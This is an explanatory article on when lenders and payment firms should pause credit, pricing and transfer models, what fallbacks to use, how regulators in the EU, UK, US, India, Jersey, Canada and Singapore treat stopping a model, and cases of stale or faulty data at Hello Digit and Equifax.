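# Pausing AI-Driven Decisions in Consumer Finance: When to Stop and What to Fall Back To

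## What does it mean to pause an automated decision about a customer?

Banks, card issuers, insurers and payment firms use statistical models to decide who gets credit, at what price, with what limit and with which offer. An automated decision is one that a system makes about a customer without a person weighing the case. Pausing it means temporarily stopping the model from deciding some or all cases, though the service may continue by other means. The fallback is whatever makes the decisions in the meantime. The common advice is to fall back on trained staff, or on fixed rules that the firm has already tested on its current customers, rather than on another, untried model.

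Firms have reason to want the ability to pause a system even without a legal duty to do so. Data suppliers have outages, customers change, and firms sometimes release faulty updates. According to *AI in Consumer Finance*, a market study by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, firms often build AI into pricing and underwriting before they have the monitoring and fault detection it needs. The study argues this more from firms' incentives than from a count of cases, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of how common the problem is.

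### One loan application, from feed to notice

Suppose a woman asks an online lender for $8,000 over three years. The lender's system typically takes her form and then pulls data about her from outside feeds: a credit bureau's file, perhaps her bank transactions, and an identity check. The lender can cut off any of these feeds, but doing so may not stop anything. Many systems replace the missing data with an average or default value, and the application then proceeds with a different score and no warning. Cutting a feed pauses the decision only if the system also holds the applications that depend on that feed.

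The system uses the raw data to compute features, the numbers that the model takes as inputs. Her monthly debt payments of $900 and monthly income of $3,600 give a debt-to-income ratio of 25%. Other features might be the share of her card limits in use or the number of months since her last missed payment. The lender can withdraw a suspect feature, but if the model was trained with it, the lender will usually need a tested version of the model that works without it.

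The model turns the features into a score, here a 4% chance that she will fail to repay. The lender can keep computing this score but stop any later step from using it. Running a model on live cases without letting its output affect customers is called a shadow run, and it lets the lender monitor the model while it is suspended.

Decision rules then turn the score into an outcome. This lender approves applications that score below 6%, refuses those above 12% and sends the rest to an underwriter. It also sets some absolute conditions, such as proof of identity. The rules are often the easiest part to change, since staff can adjust them without retraining anything. Staff can take the model out of the decision in one step by moving both cut-offs so that every case goes to an underwriter.

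The lender then sets the price. A 4% risk puts her in a band charged 14.9% a year, and some lenders adjust the rate further, for example by using a second model to estimate how likely she is to accept a higher one. Personalisation means setting an offer, price, limit or message for one customer using data about that customer. A lender can switch off the personal adjustment and charge everyone in the band the same rate without changing how it approves applications.

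Last, the system sends her a notice with either an offer or a refusal and the reasons for it. Holding the notice is the final chance to stop the decision while causing only a delay. Once she has read it, she may sign or give up on the car she meant to buy, and the firm is then correcting a decision rather than pausing it. The pause also has to cover the notice template, because if an underwriter refuses her and the template still prints the model's reasons, the lender has told her something false about why she was refused.

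Where to pause an automated decision depends on which component is faulty and what other decisions use it. The credit bureau file used to assess a customer's application may also be used to set limits on existing cards and schedule collections calls. If the file is out of date and the lender pauses only the approval rules, the same bad data can still lower a customer's card limit overnight.

### Decisions differ in speed and in what a firm can undo

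Approval is only one of the decisions that firms use models to make about a customer. The table lists the main decisions and their typical timings, which vary by firm.

| Decision | Takes effect | Can the firm undo it? | Harm when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | Seconds to days | A refusal, by deciding again; a loan, hardly, once the customer has spent it | A lost purchase or home; debt the customer cannot repay |
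| Credit limit | Often overnight, in batches | A cut, within a day or so; a rise, only until the customer borrows against it | Payments that fail at the till; deeper debt |
| Price | At the offer, then for the whole term | Yes, by refund or a new rate | Overpayment, small each month and long-lasting |
| Marketing offer | Minutes to weeks | Yes, until the customer accepts | An unsuitable product, or a better one never shown |
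| Automatic transfer | Seconds, often with no request | The money, yes; the missed bill, not always | Overdraft fees, a bounced payment |
| Fraud block | Under a second | Yes, once the customer gets through to someone | A customer stranded without money; theft, if the block fails to come |
| Collections contact | Same day | No | Distress; pressure to pay what the customer needs for rent |

The useful measure for planning a pause is how much harm builds up between a fault and the moment someone acts on it. The ease of reversing a decision can be a misleading guide to that harm. A bank can lift a fraud block in a minute, but a customer at a petrol station may need the card during that minute. By contrast, a bank can discover a $6 monthly overcharge years later and still repay the customer with interest.

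The speed of the decisions also determines whether a person can pause them in time. A mortgage lender can call a meeting before the next batch of notices goes out. A payment firm whose model blocks or releases thousands of transactions a minute has no time for that, so it has to automate the pause or accept that harm will continue until someone notices.

### Four responses to a fault

"Switching it off" can mean several things. Suppose the bureau's feed for one state stops updating on a Monday. The mildest response is to alert an analyst while the model keeps deciding all applications, including those with stale data. A restriction takes some cases or inputs away from the model. For example, the lender might send applicants from that state to an underwriter and let the model handle the rest. In a full pause, the fallback decides every application. If the lender closes the service, it stops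 taking applications.

Factory engineers have argued over the same choice. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, describes the traditional practice as stopping the machine as fast as possible whenever the controls detect a fault. It proposes a step between detection and reaction, called fault evaluation, to determine whether the fault is tolerable for a while or so serious that the machine must stop immediately. A component called the decision-maker then controls the move into "degraded operation", in which the machine keeps running within set limits. The paper's everyday example is the run-flat tyre, which gets a car to the nearest workshop if the driver keeps to a maximum speed and distance. Restricting a credit model is degraded operation in this sense, and it likewise needs limits on what the model may still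 do and for how long.

The white paper also warns that workers have a motive to tamper with safety equipment when it keeps halting production. The same is probably true in lending. If staff can respond to an alert only by closing the service, and closing means losing a day's business, they will find reasons to call the alert a false alarm. Lenders therefore have good reason to keep the milder responses ready, although an alert doesn't protect customers until someone acts on it.

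### The safe state

The safe state is the condition engineers want a system to be in after a fault. The term is from functional safety, the discipline concerned with control systems whose failure can hurt people. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) defines it as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved", where EUC means the equipment under control. That definition is nearly circular on its own, but safety here means freedom from unacceptable risk.

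So a safe state may still involve some harm. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the example of road deaths. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, and Germans kept driving. If that counts as accepting the risk, then German roads were safe by the standard's wording. Ladkin finds this unsatisfactory, partly because the standard leaves open who must accept the risk. CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025) similarly defines a safe state for road vehicles as an operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk.

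For most factory machines the safe state is simple, because cutting the power stops the movement. But ZVEI notes that if a clamp needs power to hold a heavy tool, cutting the power drops the tool. A note to the IEC definition adds that in some situations a safe state exists only while someone or something continuously controls the equipment, perhaps indefinitely. An aircraft in flight is one example. The IEC also deliberately left the phrase "fail safe" out of the standard, on the ground that it suits fairly simple systems with well-understood ways of failing.

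These ideas apply to credit only by analogy, because ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines harm as physical injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, and a refused loan is none of those. But a firm can still decide beforehand which harms count and how much of each is tolerable. For an automated decision, the safe state is the condition the firm puts the system in after a fault to keep the harm within known limits.

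Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* distinguishes its concern, harm to customers, from model risk management, the discipline by which banks validate and document their models. Banks use it to check whether a model is safe for the institution, and a model can pass every such test while extracting money from customers. A safe state can also protect the institution at its customers' expense. For example, refusing every applicant protects a lender's loan book but denies all of them credit.

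### Why credit has no harmless resting position

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day, and its model approves 600 of them when it is working properly. Of the 600 approved borrowers, 18 will fail to repay, while 100 of the 400 refused applicants would have failed to repay had they been approved. These numbers are again invented, but any lender could substitute its own. Now suppose the model develops a fault, and the lender has to decide how to handle the next day's 1,000 applications.

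If it declines everyone, 582 people who would have repaid go without a loan they would normally have got. If it approves everyone, 100 more people than usual take on debts they cannot repay, with the fees and damaged credit records that follow, but 300 people whom the healthy model would have wrongly refused get loans and repay them. The two policies hurt almost entirely different people, so calling one of them cautious only makes sense if we say whom it protects.

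Making everyone wait does the most harm to applicants with the least time or money to spare, who are not a random sample of all applicants. If a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and has ten underwriters who each review 12, the queue reaches 880 after one day and 4,400 after five. Someone refinancing at leisure loses little from the delay, but someone who needs a car repaired to get to work may borrow elsewhere on worse terms or lose the job.

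This makes lending more like the aircraft than the factory press, because somebody has to go on deciding. Not every decision in the table is like this. A firm can stop personalised marketing for a week with almost no harm. It can leave credit limits where they are, which is tolerable for a while, and it can charge a standard price, though customers whose personal price was lower will pay more. Fraud blocking is at the other extreme, because releasing every payment invites theft and blocking every payment leaves every customer unable to pay. A firm therefore needs a separate safe state for each decision, which in some cases is simply to stop.

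### Who would notice the fault?

Customers can raise the alarm about an automated decision only if they know, or at least suspect, that a model made it. The best recent evidence on that point is Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), for which the research institute NORC questioned a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. Of these, 38% thought that financial companies had used AI for a long time, 34% thought that they had only recently begun, 4% thought that they had not started, and 24% were unsure.

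Consumer Reports has since described the result more starkly, writing in its text on the AI standard that two-thirds of respondents did not realise AI was already making financial decisions about them. The survey report contains no such figure. The closest is the 62% who gave any answer other than "for a long time", but that would include anyone who thinks their bank started using AI last year, and they do know that it uses AI. On a plain reading, 28% either did not know or thought that it was not happening. The question was also about companies in general, not decisions about the respondent.

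After interviewers told people that financial companies use AI, 54% picked credit and loan approval as a likely use and 43% picked personalised pricing. Only 16% believed they had received an automated credit decision themselves, and 11% a personalised price. These answers don't show how many actually had, but they suggest that most people affected by a faulty model would see an ordinary refusal or price and have no reason to report a problem.

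About 62% of the same respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI that flags fraud and freezes accounts, compared with 20% for AI that approves or denies mortgages. If an AI system made an error that affected them, 48% would want a human to review the decision.

### Conditions that should start a pause

Since complaints will arrive late or never, a firm has to look for faults itself and decide in advance how to respond. A trigger is a condition, written down beforehand, that starts a pause or a review. Triggers are hardest to set for four kinds of problems.

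A stale feed is a data source that has stopped updating, or that updates too late for the decision that relies on it. A day-old balance, for example, may be recent enough for a mortgage decision but useless for an automatic transfer. The model still produces a normal-looking score when its data is stale.

An outcome gap is a difference between groups of customers in approvals, prices or results. It is unexplained when legitimate factors such as income or existing debt do not account for it. A gap may result from unlawful discrimination, a broken input or chance in a small sample, and the firm may have to act before it knows which.

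Vulnerability signals are data suggesting that a customer is especially at risk of harm, such as signs of bereavement, illness or money trouble. A firm can use them to protect the customer. A pricing model can also use the same data to predict that the customer is unlikely to shop around, and raise the price without anyone having intended it.

There are also decisions that the firm cannot reconstruct from the stored inputs, model version, settings and rules. Such a decision may have been sound, but if the customer disputes it, the firm cannot check whether it was, or tell how many other customers any fault may have affected.

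## What do laws and supervisors say about stopping an AI system?

Legislators and supervisors have published a lot about AI in finance since 2023, but few of their texts specify when a lender should stop a model, and even fewer specify what should make the decisions instead. The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to suspend a model, but that duty will not apply to credit models until December 2027. Elsewhere, the advice is mostly that lenders should keep some way of stopping the model and decide for themselves when to use it and what to fall back to.

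The texts also differ in legal force. A firm that breaks a law can face fines or a court case. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator hopes to find when it examines a firm, and a firm can usually depart from it for good reasons. Drafts are not binding, though firms often start preparing for them. Published examples of good practice mainly show what a regulator is inclined to favor. A lender planning for a pause needs to know whether a text specifies a trigger, gives somebody the power or duty to stop the model, and provides for a fallback.

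### The European duty to suspend

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to assess people's creditworthiness, set their credit scores, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the duties described below don't apply to the fraud block. They probably don't apply to personalised marketing offers either.

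Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system. A bank that builds its own model is both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's word for whoever uses the system. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar and bring it "to a halt in a safe state". The drafters borrowed "safe state" from engineering without defining it, so Article 14 doesn't settle whether a lender that stops scoring and leaves every applicant waiting has reached one.

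Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Providers may use "backup or fail-safe plans" to make them robust, but they may also choose another way. The article also covers technical redundancy in general, which could mean a second copy of the same model on another server. That copy would help in an outage, but it would make the same bad decisions if the model is biased or out of date.

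The duty to stop is in Article 26. A deployer must monitor the system. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The definition of risk comes from EU product law, which counts only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Even so, "reason to consider" requires much less than proof. If a lender finds that its model refuses women more often than men with the same income and debts, it would probably have to suspend the model before establishing the cause, because equal treatment is a fundamental right.

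A model that only loses the lender money by misjudging defaults would not trigger the duty. A model that grants loans people cannot repay might trigger it, depending on whether over-lending endangers a fundamental right, which lawyers could argue either way. The article does not specify who or what should handle applications once the lender has suspended the model.

The Act also lets banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial law. This provision refers only to monitoring, so a bank probably cannot use it to avoid suspending a model. But the two duties appear in the same paragraph, which leaves some doubt, and courts are unlikely to resolve it before the duties apply. The EU has moved the compliance date for lenders from August 2026 to December 2027, and until then no lender has to suspend a credit model under Article 26.

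### A customer's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still automate such a decision if a contract with the customer requires it, a law allows it or the customer has explicitly agreed. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer have a person at the lender intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

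This right applies only to the individual customer who asks. It does not oblige the lender to pause the model for everyone else, even when a reviewer finds a fault that must have affected thousands of applications. It also does not ensure that the lender has enough staff for a pause. The lender in the earlier example refuses 400 people a day, and its underwriters can review 120 cases a day. If one in ten refused applicants asks for a person, the underwriters have 40 cases to review each day, a third of their capacity. If the lender paused the model, they would have to review all 1,000 applications.

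Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority limit or ban a firm's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. An authority could use this power against a credit model that processes data unlawfully, but it would first have to learn of the problem, and it has no duty to arrange for anyone else to make the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

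The ruling matters for fallbacks because a lender that pauses its own model will often still buy the bureau's score. If its underwriters refuse nearly everyone with a low score, that score in effect determines the outcome, even though a person signs each refusal. Manual review is a real alternative only if the underwriters have enough information and time to disagree with the score.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British firms have been able to automate significant decisions in most circumstances, with tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell customers about these decisions and let them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the outcome. The rules apply unless a person was meaningfully involved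 in the decision. As in the EU, a customer's request starts a review of that one case and doesn't pause the system.

Some supervisors doubt that a human reviewer is much of a safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, consider keeping overall accountability for AI more important than human review. A firm can do both, but if the executives are right, adding human approval does not relieve the firm of deciding when the model itself should stop.

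### India's kill switch

In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India published a draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, that comes close to covering all three parts of a pause. Under the draft, lenders should have "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" for AI models. If a model's risk rises above the level the lender has chosen to accept, the lender should act promptly, for instance by restricting, repairing or retiring the model, and report to a committee of the board. Its continuity plans should fall back to manual work, a substitute or a back-up if a model becomes unavailable, gets worse or fails.

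The draft also called for overseers with enough expertise to challenge a model. It warned of decision fatigue and of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's output without checking it. Both would be serious risks in a manual fallback, when a few underwriters suddenly face a long queue.

Under one clause, lenders were not to use any model that harms consumers. Read literally, that would rule out every credit model, because even the healthy model in the earlier example refuses 300 people a day who would have repaid. A lender therefore has to read the clause as covering only unacceptable levels or kinds of harm, and would have to decide for itself what is unacceptable.

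The guidance became final on 3 December 2026, in a looser form. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, lenders must still be able to override or shut down AI models, and the ban on harmful models remains. But the central bank set no date for the guidance to take effect. It also declined to prescribe uniform standards for kill switches, human oversight or validation (the independent testing of a model), although some respondents had asked for them. It added safeguards for AI that generates content or can act on its own, according to *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026).

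Two of the changes affect fallbacks. The June draft counted decision rules as models, and even spreadsheets that lenders used to set interest rates. The final version excludes deterministic rule-based systems that are not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A lender's emergency rule set may therefore no longer need the validation required for a model. If the rules are material to its business, Mint notes, the lender must still apply "appropriate risk management and governance processes", but can decide what those are.

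A scorecard, a simple points-based credit model, probably still meets the definition because analysts usually derive its points from repayment data. Oddly, the lender would have to validate a carefully built scorecard before falling back on it, but might not have to validate a list of cut-offs that a manager wrote quickly.

The other change allows lenders, in exceptional circumstances, to deploy a new model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals. The sudden failure of the main model could well count as exceptional. So the guidance does not clearly prohibit replacing a faulty model with an untested one, which the common advice warns against.

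### American guidance without a stop rule

In the United States, the main text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The Fed issued it with the two other federal bank regulators on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on which banks had based their model controls. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they may still act against a bank that breaks the law or runs its models unsafely.

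SR 26-2 neither instructs banks to suspend a model nor specifies a fallback. When a model's results fall outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the remedies it lists are to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model, or to apply an overlay (a manual correction to its output). The model can stay in use during all of these. Under the stricter 2011 letter, if validation revealed significant deficiencies, banks were not to use the model, or were to use it only under very tight constraints, until they had resolved them.

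The regulators leave the same two loopholes as India's. They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical or financial theory behind them. They also accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it. In that case, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. These precautions are sensible for an untested replacement, but weaker than having a tested one ready.

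A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. Generative AI produces text or other content, and agentic AI takes actions with some independence. The guidance does apply to the more conventional statistical or machine-learning models that produce most credit scores. But for a lender that used a language model to read bank statements and recommend refusals, it offers only a reminder to choose appropriate controls. Indian regulators, by contrast, added safeguards for the same kinds of AI.

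The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of US national banks, also has a framework for its examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including for credit decisions. The framework includes sections on human control, performance monitoring and operational resilience, which is a bank's ability to keep services going through a disruption. Although it is written for examiners, banks can use it to learn what examiners may ask.

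### British rules on restricting models

British supervisors come closer to a stop rule. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles on model risk in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. It expects a bank to consider restricting a model when validation reveals serious deficiencies or performance tests show a significant breach. The bank might allow the model only under strict controls, or bar it from certain uses. Under the earlier definitions, these are restrictions rather than full pauses, although barring a credit model from approving loans would amount to a pause for the applicants.

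The principles in SS1/23 apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Many smaller lenders lack this permission, so the principles do not apply to them, but they still have to follow other rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists SS1/23 and the regimes on senior managers' accountability, operational resilience and outsourcing among those that can already apply to problems with AI. Which of these a lender has to follow depends on what kind of firm it is.

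The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers, published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies and stresses that they create no new requirements. The FCA found that firms using AI safely had, among other features, clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers. An escalation trigger requires someone to report a problem to a more senior person, which is useful only if that person can stop the model.

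The FCA also found that some firms had started using AI tools before setting up governance for them. According to an account in the National Law Review, these firms had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions when risks emerged, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. This may be the FCA's most practical finding for pausing a system. If an analyst notices on Monday that a data feed has stopped, but the lender takes until Thursday to establish who may suspend the model, it will have made three days of decisions on stale data.

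The same account describes firms that had built products around a single AI model without a workable alternative. One had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the model. Another firm, by contrast, had designed its service so that it didn't depend on one provider. The lawyers conclude that firms should keep fallback and exit arrangements in case a model or provider becomes unavailable. This doesn't address the harder case, in which the model is available but produces bad decisions.

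### Jersey treats outages, drift and bias differently

The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (July 2026) shows the same gap more clearly because it considers faults separately. The Commission, the island's financial regulator, says the guidance creates no new requirements. Three of the guidance's scenarios concern AI that goes wrong.

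In scenario 3, a firm uses an outside AI service to read new customers' documents and spot signs of money laundering. The service goes down, but the firm keeps accepting customers without the check. The regulator suggests that the firm pause or limit new accounts, or review them by hand, and that it keep a manual fallback ready.

Scenario 4 is about drift. A fraud model works well until fraudsters change their methods, and the firm notices the decline only after a serious fraud. The suggested controls include agreed performance measures, thresholds for review or escalation, more human review when performance drops and, if needed, "rules-based or manual fallback controls".

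In Scenario 5, the biased credit model, a review suggests that comparable applicants may be getting different results that objective credit factors do not explain. The regulator suggests testing outcomes for fairness, checking the model's features and training data, and ensuring customers can challenge decisions, but it does not mention a pause or a fallback.

A plausible reason for the difference is that an outage is easy to confirm, while an outcome gap may have an innocent explanation that takes weeks to find, and stopping the model in the meantime also harms people. But the omission does harm too. The model keeps refusing people while analysts test the features and training data, and the right to challenge a refusal protects only those who suspect something is wrong. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the suspicion in scenario 5 could by itself require suspension. Discrimination law may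 also require the firm to act, even if the guidance does not.

An appendix to the guidance partly fills the gap by suggesting an explicit fallback or manual override for higher-impact uses, and the regulator gives lending decisions as an example. A Jersey lender that follows this suggestion would have a fallback for the biased model, but it would still have to decide for itself whether suspected bias is a reason to switch to the fallback.

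### Canada and Singapore

Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers finished revising its model risk guideline, E-23, in 2025. The revised guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers both AI models and older statistical ones. Institutions are to manage each model from design to retirement, with more care for riskier models, and to define their own standards for monitoring models and taking them out of use. Lenders can include a trigger for stopping a model in those standards, but the supervisor doesn't set one.

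The Monetary Authority of Singapore released proposed guidelines on AI risk management for consultation in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes to AI systems, again in proportion to the risk. Like the Canadian guideline, they describe what a firm's controls should cover but let each firm decide how bad a result must be before the firm acts.

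### What the texts leave to firms

The table compares the texts that go into most detail on stopping a system or reviewing its decisions.

| Text | Force | Trigger | Stopping | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on credit scoring from December 2027 | Reason to consider that use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer must suspend use | Backup plans, as an option |
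| GDPR and UK data law | Binding now | A customer's request | Review of one decision; authorities can halt processing | A person, for that customer |
| India's final guidance | Guidance with no start date | Set by the lender | Ability to override or shut down | The draft named manual work, substitutes and back-ups |
| SR 26-2, Federal Reserve | Guidance, not enforceable | The bank's own performance thresholds | None; the bank adjusts or rebuilds the model | None |
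| SS1/23, UK | Supervisory expectation for some banks | Serious deficiency or significant breach in performance tests | The bank considers restricting or barring use | Mainly a matter for the resilience rules |
| FCA examples, UK | Good practice | Escalation triggers set by the firm | Left to the firm | Arrangements for losing a model or provider |
| Jersey Financial Services Commission | Guidance | Outage or falling performance | Pause or limit, for an outage | Manual review, or rules for drift |

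The supervisors agree most firmly that a firm is accountable for what its models do, even if it bought them from someone else. A lender therefore cannot blame its supplier when a faulty model is left running. The supervisors also agree that controls should be proportionate to the risk. This is reasonable, since a marketing model and a mortgage model do not need the same safeguards, but it also lets a firm argue that its own models need very few.

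None of the texts in the table sets a numerical threshold for stopping a credit model. They give no maximum age for a data feed, no limit on the error in predicted defaults and no limit on the outcome gap between groups. Suppose two lenders both predict that 4% of their borrowers will default, and 6% do. If one lender's policy is to pause its model when defaults reach 5% and the other's is to pause at 8%, only the first stops its model, though both have followed their policies.

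Critics of the Indian draft objected to this freedom. In ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026), the lawyer Dhruv Garg argued that the central bank should set uniform benchmarks for measuring drift and explainability, and should place lending models in a high-risk tier everywhere. Otherwise, he warned, firms would have compliance gaps and different standards. The final guidance gave firms even more freedom than the draft.

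A common number could easily be wrong for many of the firms using it. Hindustan Times' *AI lending trap*, an opinion piece on the draft, points out that a widely used cut-off for measuring shifts in a lender's customers is an industry convention and does not separate safe models from unsafe ones. A model can also keep ranking borrowers correctly while underestimating how many will default, so a lender watching only the ranking would miss the problem. The piece recommends looking for several warning signs at once, such as changed approval rates together with more disagreement between underwriters and the model.

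That is a good argument against one threshold for all lenders, but a weaker one against requiring each lender to set and record its own. A supervisor could ask for the threshold, the reasons for it and a record of what happened when the model crossed it, without choosing the threshold for the lender. The PRA and the FCA already tend towards this approach with their performance tests and escalation triggers. Staff would also find it harder to dismiss an alert as a false alarm if the threshold were written down.

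## When are the data or the model too unreliable to go on?

When a credit model starts making odd decisions, it makes sense to check the data before the model. An engineer can often confirm within minutes that a data feed has stopped. Showing that the model is out of date takes far longer, because the evidence is whether customers repay their recent loans, and they have not yet had time to do so.

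### How a feed goes wrong

Suppose the lender in the earlier example works out the applicant's monthly income of $3,600 from her bank transactions. The feed can be late, so that Friday's transactions arrive on Monday. It can be frozen, so that a file arrives on time every morning but contains last Thursday's data. Part of it can be missing, perhaps because one bank's customers have dropped out. It can also be coded wrongly. If the supplier switches from monthly to yearly income without warning, the model takes $43,200 as her monthly income, and her debt-to-income ratio falls from 25% to 2%. Even when the data are fresh and correctly coded, their meaning can change. If a wage-advance app starts paying customers through their employers, a loan looks like salary.

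To catch a frozen feed, the lender needs two timestamps on each record, one for when the source recorded the fact and one for when the lender received it. The data's age is the time since the first timestamp. If a feed keeps resending last Thursday's data, a lender that checks only the arrival time will accept it every morning. The source's timestamp can also be too recent, because some suppliers stamp a file when they export it rather than when the events happened. A simple extra check is whether the data has changed. If 10,000 customers apparently neither spent nor earned a cent overnight, the feed is frozen, even if its timestamps are current.

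Each input also needs a maximum age, which depends on both the input and the decision. The lender can set this limit by rescoring past applications with older data. Suppose it rescores last month's 30,000 applications and finds that day-old bureau data would have changed 0.1% of the decisions, week-old data 0.8%, and month-old data 4%. If it can tolerate changes to 1% of decisions, it can use bureau data up to a week old. This method works less well where the harm comes from a few bad days. For example, a day-old bank balance is badly wrong on the day the rent goes out, even though it is nearly right on most other days.

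When an input passes its limit, the system has to treat it as missing and use the default values described earlier. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026), a study of credit models, replaces missing numbers with the median, a common choice that does little harm when a few fields are blank. But if the income feed fails and the median is $4,200, the model treats every applicant as earning $4,200. Someone who earns $2,000 may get a loan they can't afford, and someone who earns $9,000 may be refused. Average income barely changes, so a dashboard that tracks only averages won't reveal the problem.

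A lender can detect a failed data feed by marking each value it fills in for missing data and counting the marks. If 2% of applications normally have a filled-in income and 60% have one this morning, the feed has failed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes something similar for monitoring software. When no indicator is available for part of its assessment, the software keeps the last valid reading but raises a separate "monitoring-impaired" status, so that staff don't take the lack of new readings as a sign that nothing is wrong.

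### A savings transfer on yesterday's balance

An app might move 5% of a customer's bank balance into savings each morning. If the customer has $1,400 on Monday night and his $1,350 rent goes out at six on Tuesday morning, he has $50 left. At nine the app, still using Monday's closing balance, moves $70. This overdraws his account by $20, and his bank charges him $35.

The balance was nine hours old, so a 24-hour age limit would not have helped. A one-hour limit would have made the app skip the transfer. Missing one day's saving would have done him little harm, so an automatic transfer should stop by itself as soon as the balance is too old. Many bank transfers settle a day or more after the app requests them, so even with a live balance, the app has to allow for bills due before the money moves.

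Hello Digit, a Californian savings app, charged customers $5 a month to decide how much they could spare. In August 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that its transfers routinely overdrew their accounts, although the app told them that it "never transfers more than you can afford". The company received complaints about overdrafts every day and nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement from 2017 onwards, which it often refused. Until at least mid-2020, it would reimburse a customer for no more than two overdrafts, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022).

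In its announcement, the agency blamed a "faulty algorithm" without explaining the fault. JD Supra's *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine* reports that the agency alleged the company knew the algorithm sometimes relied on "stale or inaccurate information". Hello Digit did not admit the allegations. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* quotes the order's description of the service, in which the app connected to customers' bank accounts through another company's platform. That connection is another point where a balance can become outdated. So stale data was probably part of the cause, but nobody has published how many of the overdrafts came from stale balances and how many from poor predictions based on accurate ones.

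Hello Digit itself estimated that its service overdrew 1–2% of its users, Vixio reports, although the company had promised no overdrafts. It had this estimate and daily complaints, and it could have stopped the transfers with almost no harm, but it continued them. A written trigger at, say, one overdraft per thousand users would have made the company decide much sooner whether to stop.

The order did not require it either. The CFPB found deception because the app had promised no overdrafts and full reimbursement. *Hello Digit, LLC*, the agency's summary of the case, lists a ban on misrepresenting the tool, a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 in redress, but mentions no duty to suspend transfers and no limit on how old a balance can be.

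### Equifax's wrong date

On 17 March 2022 Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some of the inputs depend on the current date, such as how long ago someone paid a credit card late. After the change, the server calculated these from a fixed date. If that date was a year old, for example, a late payment from 30 months ago would have looked only 18 months old, and the score would have been too low.

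The error lasted until 8 April. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) reports that, by Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax sold these scores to lenders, who may have offered thousands of people worse terms as a result. In some cases it also sold the wrong inputs, which other companies could have used to calculate their own scores. The order attributes the error to "test code" that Equifax had put into its live system.

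Regulators acted almost three years later. In January 2025, Equifax agreed to pay New York $725,000 over a coding error, Daily Voice reports. A federal order followed two days later with a $15 million penalty. That penalty also covered years of mishandled customer disputes, so it is a poor guide to what the scoring error alone would have cost. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

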